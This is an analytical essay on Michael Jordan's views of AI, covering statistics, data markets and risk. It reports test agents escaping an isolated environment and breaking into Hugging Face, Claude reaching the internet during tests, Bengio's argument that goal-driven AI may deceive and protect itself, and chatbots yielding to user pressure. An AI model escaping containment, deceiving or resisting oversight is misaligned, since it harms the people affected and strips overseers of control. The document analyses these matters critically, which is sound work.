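The same thing happened with AlphaFold. Biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in stretches that have no fixed shape. An earlier team had answered the question by treating AlphaFold's predictions as measurements. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points for which the truth was known, and in each of 100 trials hid most of the true values. The predictions alone gave a very narrow range that was far above the true strength of the association. To establish that there was an association, the researchers needed 316 labeled cases with their method and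 799 without the predictions. In five other applications, their method reduced the number of labeled cases needed by amounts ranging from 15% for gene expression to 58% for classifying galaxies.

Jordan told the student journal that a model can be accurate on average but wrong in the cases that matter, because scientists ask about things nobody has studied much. The paper shows that the errors exist but does not test this explanation. Chatbot users may have the same problem. According to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that people run into a model's errors in the gaps where they most need help.

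The formula for an average is an old one from survey statistics, as the paper acknowledges. The paper adds a general method that works for many other quantities and with any model, however opaque. Other researchers are already improving on it. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a narrower range on the AlphaFold problem.

In its basic form, the method requires the labeled cases to be typical of the rest. In the AlphaFold trials they were, because the researchers drew them at random. The clinic in Jordan's ultrasound story would have had labels only for women who chose an amniocentesis, and they may have differed from those who declined. The method also corrects an average, so it cannot show whether an individual patient's prediction is wrong. For individual predictions, Jordan and his colleagues work on conformal prediction, which puts a range around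 each output.

### A market for personal data

In the 2025 paper, Jordan expected many of the measurements needed for such corrections to stay with the people or companies that own them. This is one reason he treats data as an economic good. In *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when companies sell data.

The market has users, platforms and data buyers. Users want good service from platforms but don't want buyers to learn about them. Platforms, such as payment companies, gain from having users and from selling their data, and must cover their own costs. Buyers, such as advertisers, want to learn as much as possible while paying as little as possible. Platforms can protect users by adding random noise to the data before selling it.

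The game has four stages. Platforms first decide whether to enter and how much noise to add. The user then decides which platforms to join, the platforms set prices, and the buyer decides what to purchase.

The main result is that competition between platforms helps the buyer but does not necessarily help the user. Suppose two platforms each offer a service worth 0.5 to the user. As long as the user has some net benefit left, either platform can add slightly less noise and sell more accurate data without losing the user. Both do this until the user's privacy loss equals the services' combined value of 1.0. The buyer benefits because the platforms' data overlap, so neither can charge the full value of its own.

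The authors then compared possible regulations. The table applies their formulas to an invented case in which one platform covers its costs without selling data and the other must sell some to stay in business. Any minimum noise level is the highest at which the second platform can stay in business.

| Rule | Value of services | Privacy loss | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
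| No platform may sell data | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same minimum noise for both | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Ban for the first platform, minimum noise for the second | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A complete ban would be best if both platforms could survive it, but here it drives one out and the user loses a service. The best rule in the table is strict with large companies that don't need the money and lenient with smaller ones that do.

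This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, where Jordan describes a similar market and lets the platforms set the noise level because users will shop around for privacy. In the 2024 model, users do shop around, and without regulation they end up with nothing. The model also assumes that users know exactly how much noise each platform adds, which is unrealistic because people often accept terms without reading them. His own research therefore makes a better case for regulation than for leaving the market alone.

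Jordan returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, an interview on the Scaling Theory podcast. According to host Thibault Schrepel's notes, he drew on his work on data markets to discuss regulation. He was frustrated that the public debate was split between people who want to build ever bigger models and people who fear the machines will kill everyone.

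### Do language models have error bars?

Schrepel also reports Jordan's argument that language models have no error bars, that they sound equally certain whatever one tells them, and that nobody tracks how old or representative their data are. The usual test of the claim about certainty is calibration. If a well-calibrated model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right.

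Recent evidence, including the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test, supports Jordan's view that language models are overconfident. The 2025 paper cites a study by Fengfei Sun and colleagues from the same year, which found language models overconfident about their own answers. Su (2025) agrees with Jordan in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that statistics should provide part of the remedy, because these models learn from data and produce their output partly at random.

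But saying that language models have "no error bars" is too strong, because they compute a probability for every possible next word. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right. OpenAI made this comparison for its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before the company trained the model to be a helpful assistant, the probabilities closely matched its accuracy, so they were a usable measure of its uncertainty. That training made the match less close.

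Jordan's own experience also contradicts the claim that the models sound equally certain whatever users tell them. On High Signal he described asking ChatGPT about recent political events in Italy. It gave a confident answer and cited an article. When he mentioned another article that disagreed, it became less confident, and he found he could lead it wherever he liked. He said much the same in 2025 on Thriving on Overload, that a model tends to be "oversure" and then changes its answer completely. It is reasonable for a model to become less confident when given contrary evidence, but not to start out so confident or to give way to anyone who pushes.

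His point about the age of data is the most convincing. A model can be well calibrated on a set of test questions even if its data predates a hospital's purchase of a new scanner. Chatbots that search the web and cite pages with their dates give users part of what he asked for, but users can't tell from a list of links how much less confident they should be when a source is old.

### Who will write Wikipedia?

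In the same interview, Jordan explained how AI summaries had weakened the incentive to write Wikipedia. The available figures cover only readers. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and to AI summaries in search results. It noticed the fall only after improving its detection of bots posing as people, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

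Fewer readers could mean fewer writers, since people often start editing after finding something wrong in an article. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's warning that there may be fewer volunteers and donors. That warning is about the future, and an 8% fall in reading does not show that anyone has stopped writing, so Jordan's claim is plausible but not yet established.

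His remedy is a market that returns value to contributors. This suits musicians and news publishers, who want to be paid. It suits Wikipedia less well, because its editors are volunteers, and small payments might put off people who write for pleasure or to be useful.

### Does it matter where the knowledge came from?

An obvious objection to the collectivist view is that drawing on many people need not limit what a system can do. Jordan's own remark about the desert island illustrates this, since Einstein also got nearly everything he knew from other people and then worked out something none of them had known.

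Language models have now done this too, producing two proofs that the crowd did not have, though the methods may owe a great deal to the crowd. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture rests on a construction that was new to a specialist who had worked on the problem for years. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, and announced it.

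Jordan does not really contest this. He said in 2025 that whether a language model is smart is "almost beside the point", and that the results at such a scale were better than one would have thought. He rejects a related argument by Geoffrey Hinton, who expects superintelligence to come from many copies of a digital brain that pool what they learn. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, quotes him as saying that no step in the argument is credible. His reason in 2025 was that nobody has figured out human intelligence. But engineers might not need to, just as they built aircraft without completely understanding birds.

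His better answer is about access to information. Scaling Theory reports that he sees little point in one all-knowing model, since people and companies keep much of what they know to themselves, for privacy or to stay ahead of competitors. More intelligence would help a routing app guess which drivers are in a hurry, but the drivers would still know better. He made the same argument for markets in 2019, and it holds however intelligent the model is.

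Jordan's argument shows that even a very capable AI would have to bargain, offer choices and pay for information, as people do, but not that such an AI is impossible or far away, or that people would remain better at bargaining. The 2025 paper allows for markets in which some participants are intelligent machines. Thousands of copies of one model, each working for a different company with that company's private data, would fit Jordan's picture quite well and could still be far more capable than the people they worked for.

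## His 2026 statements on superintelligence, risk and regulation

Jordan gave two long interviews in 2026, one before and one after a summer in which fear of AI came to dominate public discussion of it. Machine Learning Street Talk published the first, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), on 21 May. Cerf interviewed him for the second in a Paris café in late September, and the newspaper Libération published it on 4 October.

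Two events came between them. During a July test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had also got into real systems during tests.

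On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

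### "A science-fiction term"

When Cerf suggested that Jordan considered superintelligence an absurd idea, Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He said it was harmless to discuss occasionally but very harmful as the main topic. In May he had called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "a PR term" that distorts research and business plans.

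The effect on people in their twenties bothered him most. He said they want to build things that help their families, and famous researchers tell them either that the technology may wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing", but cited no evidence of how common the reaction is. Coxon did leave the industry, but he said it was because of the companies' conduct. A warning can also be true even if it is demoralizing. Nor does learning about failures necessarily drive people out of a field, since civil engineers study collapsed bridges in training and most still go on to build bridges.

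Jordan has a point about the term AGI, which has no agreed definition and which companies use to promote themselves. But this is a reason to describe the systems more precisely, and even a precise description of them in late 2026 alarms some of the people who build them. In May he expected language models to make mathematicians faster without putting them out of work. Models had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics by the end of November, so he underestimated what they could do, though mathematicians still have jobs.

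Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that future systems would always miss "a little bit of the point" because they would lack the knowledge people have only in the moment. But he also conceded that they could still be "even more clever", and he thought that was okay. So his objection is mainly to superintelligence as a goal. Someone who thinks the goal is foolish could easily agree with Coxon's separate claim that companies are pursuing it and may reach it before anyone knows how to control the result.

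### Hinton's argument about copies

Jordan finds no credible step in the argument that Geoffrey Hinton summarized for the BBC in May 2023, after leaving Google. Hinton said that people are biological systems and language models are digital ones, so a model can have many copies with the same parameters. The copies "can learn separately but share their knowledge instantly", as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

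The sharing is ordinary arithmetic. Each of N identical copies reads different data and works out how its parameters should change to reduce its errors. All the copies then make the average change:

new parameters = old parameters + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N

The copies are identical again afterwards, and each has learned from everything the others read. If 1,000 copies each read a different 1,000 pages, each ends up having learned from a million pages. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to explain things to each other in words, which is slow.

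In Jordan's paraphrase, the argument begins with the belief that researchers have worked out how the brain operates and can reproduce it in silicon. He disputed that belief in May, saying that the brain is far beyond current networks and that a neuroscientist would call the comparison a cartoon. He had argued much the same in 2014, and he may well be right about the brain. His paraphrase has some basis, since Hinton thinks that language models understand sentences in much the way people do. But the argument about copies doesn't depend on the belief that researchers understand the brain and can reproduce it. Hinton told the BBC that the intelligence under development was "very different from the intelligence we have", and this difference was what worried him.

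Jordan only dismisses the next step, which is to copy such a brain many times and pool the copies. He called this science fiction and added, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." Yet this is the best-supported part of the argument, because companies already train large models by averaging the changes from many copies.

The last step, from pooled learning to superintelligence, is the weakest. Pooling gives a model more experience, but the gains from more data tend to shrink, and copies that all share an error can't correct one another. Most chatbots don't update their parameters as they talk to users, so copies used at different companies don't currently pool their experience. Jordan could have pressed these objections. His own argument that people keep much of what they know to themselves also applies, since copies can't pool information that none of them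 has. That argument is weaker for mathematics or AI research, where a model can produce new results and check them itself.

Hinton also expects danger because more control over its surroundings could help a system with almost any task. A system that can set its own intermediate goals may therefore seek control even if nobody wanted it to. Jordan did not address this argument in either conversation, beyond saying that he did not expect such systems to take over. He worried more about the relationship between labor and capital.

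### AI that speeds up AI research

In May Jordan said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, "just feels like a metaphor". He did not see it getting out of control like a virus. By November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that is a share of the added speed, Anthropic would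 be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

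Even so, self-improvement is no longer only a metaphor. Whether it runs away depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months of research. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, the times are 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the total never reaches two years, however many generations follow. If instead each generation is 50% harder to develop than the last, and better AI cuts the time by a third, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 × ⅔ = 12 months, and so does every one after it. METR's estimate isn't enough to determine which case applies, though METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year.

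METR's judgments of the present danger are more favorable to Jordan. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. This was a fairly light review of a company document, and Anthropic had a veto over the review's publication that it did not use. But the reviewers' job is to look for such dangers. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

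However, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the models' training, and called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A risk that is low for this reason will rise as the models improve. In the November review, METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done. Jordan and METR therefore agree that the risk was low in the summer of 2026, but METR's reasoning gives little reason to expect it to be low in 2028.

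### Explosions and autopilots

Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face hack was "fear marketing" or a sign of something new. Jordan said it was both, "but above all, these are bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. According to Jordan, OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He said people who expect an AI catastrophe then turned the result into a story about self-aware machines plotting to destroy humanity.

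The companies' own accounts support much of this. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability, and that the break-in was an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI also reports unexpected behavior by agents in May and an outage they caused in early July, so the break-in was not the first sign of trouble.

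Anthropic's failure was simpler. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all four of the company's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January and was discovered seven months later, in August.

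But Jordan was wrong that OpenAI let its agents do whatever they wanted. OpenAI had put them in an isolated environment, and they got around the controls. His comparison with chemistry fails here because a gas under pressure will escape through a weak valve but does not look for one. Engineers who want to contain a capable agent have to plan for it to try one way out after another, as they would for a burglar trying to get in, even if it has no awareness or ill will.

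Few safety researchers would disagree with the rest of what he said. Their concern doesn't depend on machines being self-aware, and the hack illustrates it, since the models did harm while pursuing a goal that people had given them. Jordan and the safety researchers both want containment that works and evidence that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. METR's president opened his testimony at a Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI" with remarks much less dramatic than the title. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

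Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" was a buzzword and that safety belongs to the whole system around a model. He saw nothing wrong with building something without understanding it, provided the builder can predict roughly how it will behave and puts the right things around it. People deal with each other this way too. If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, for example, a diagram of the network's insides does not help them. The bank could instead show them 50 similar applicants, some of whom got the loan, so that they can see what to change. He also said that aircraft crash far less often than in his childhood, and credited the combination of autopilots and human pilots who can step in.

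His interviewer raised two good objections. The first was that flying from A to B is a well-specified problem. Jordan partly accepted this, but said weather changes and people do stupid things in the air too. The second was the old philosophical example of a chicken that learns to expect food from the farmer every morning, until one day the farmer wrings its neck. Past behavior is a poor guide when the situation changes. Jordan's own work on AlphaFold shows the same problem, since the model was accurate on average but misleading on a new question. His approach suits loan decisions, where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and small enough to correct, but it is much less reassuring about a rare failure that nobody could undo.

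### Warnings as theater

Jordan was harshest about motives. He told Cerf that the companies' calls to slow down were "theater", a way of looking like the good guys while carrying on, and that they wanted total control over how governments regulated them. He thought that once publicly traded, they would tell shareholders they had missed a quarterly target because they were saving humanity. He said young employees who resign get attention and feel virtuous, and already have their stock options.

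This view has some merit. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and skeptics have long suspected that talk of dangerous AI is a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Anthropic's redactions also show how much control a company can have over the evidence about itself.

But a company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true, just as a roofer's interest in selling repairs doesn't show whether a roof leaks. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence either way. A listener should then go back to what they believed before and look for better evidence, rather than conclude that the danger is unreal.

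The motives also differ, since Coxon was criticizing the companies. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he did not call their safety work fake but thought it inadequate against the pressure they were under. He said that researchers see the danger and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Jordan described the young people at these companies as often not really engineers, an odd description of Coxon, who had trained models at both.

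Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic was about to sell shares, so these statements are unlikely to have been marketing. The 10% is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it, and Jordan could fairly ask for its error bars. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan is more informative because he is in a position to know.

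Not all calls for regulation suit the companies. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would end the main business of both firms. Jordan's own comparisons to chemical plants and airliners are also awkward for him, because both are among the most heavily regulated products of engineering. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified the design. If AI companies should behave like chemical engineers, it is natural to ask for similar rules.

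Jordan made an exception for Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, who was a postdoctoral researcher with him in the early 1990s. He said Bengio was "a little different" because he "takes action" on safety. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argued that AI trained to pursue goals in the world may learn to deceive people and protect itself. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals of its own. It would also represent its uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfidence, which is close to what Jordan has wanted since 2014.

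Jordan's exception for Bengio weakens his general charge. Bengio and Hinton hold similar beliefs about the danger, so if those beliefs deserve respect when Bengio acts on them, Jordan should answer them when Hinton states them. Jordan's complaint that Hinton never created a company with real services for real people is a reason to doubt Hinton's judgment about products, but it has no bearing on whether copies of a model can pool what they learn.

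### A forecast about open-weight models

Jordan also made a new, testable prediction. He told Cerf that companies adopting AI would rather manage it themselves than send money to Anthropic or OpenAI, and that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now let them do so. He was "almost certain" that companies would come to see this as viable and that the market would then move. He said this could threaten the existence of both firms, though their collapse would not necessarily bring down the economy. He thought Anthropic had found somewhat more of a market, in programming, but might not keep its lead.

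The first part already has some support. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairmen wanted restrictions, so they had a reason to emphasize the trend, and a list of well-known adopters does not show how much work has moved to Chinese models. They recommended barring the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, which would slow the shift if Congress agreed.

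Revenue does not yet show a collapse. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. OpenAI's growth may since have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Losses that large make OpenAI vulnerable to cheaper rivals. But two flat months don't establish a trend, and customers might have gone to Anthropic or Google instead.

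Jordan gave no date for his forecast. It would look right if, over the next few years, businesses moved a large share of their AI work to models they run themselves and revenue at both companies fell. If businesses adopted open-weight models for routine work but kept paying for the strongest models for the rest, he would be right about adoption but wrong about the threat to the two companies. If he is right about both, thousands of companies running their own copies will have to supply the engineering discipline he wants, and no developer will be able to recall a model that turns out to be unsafe.
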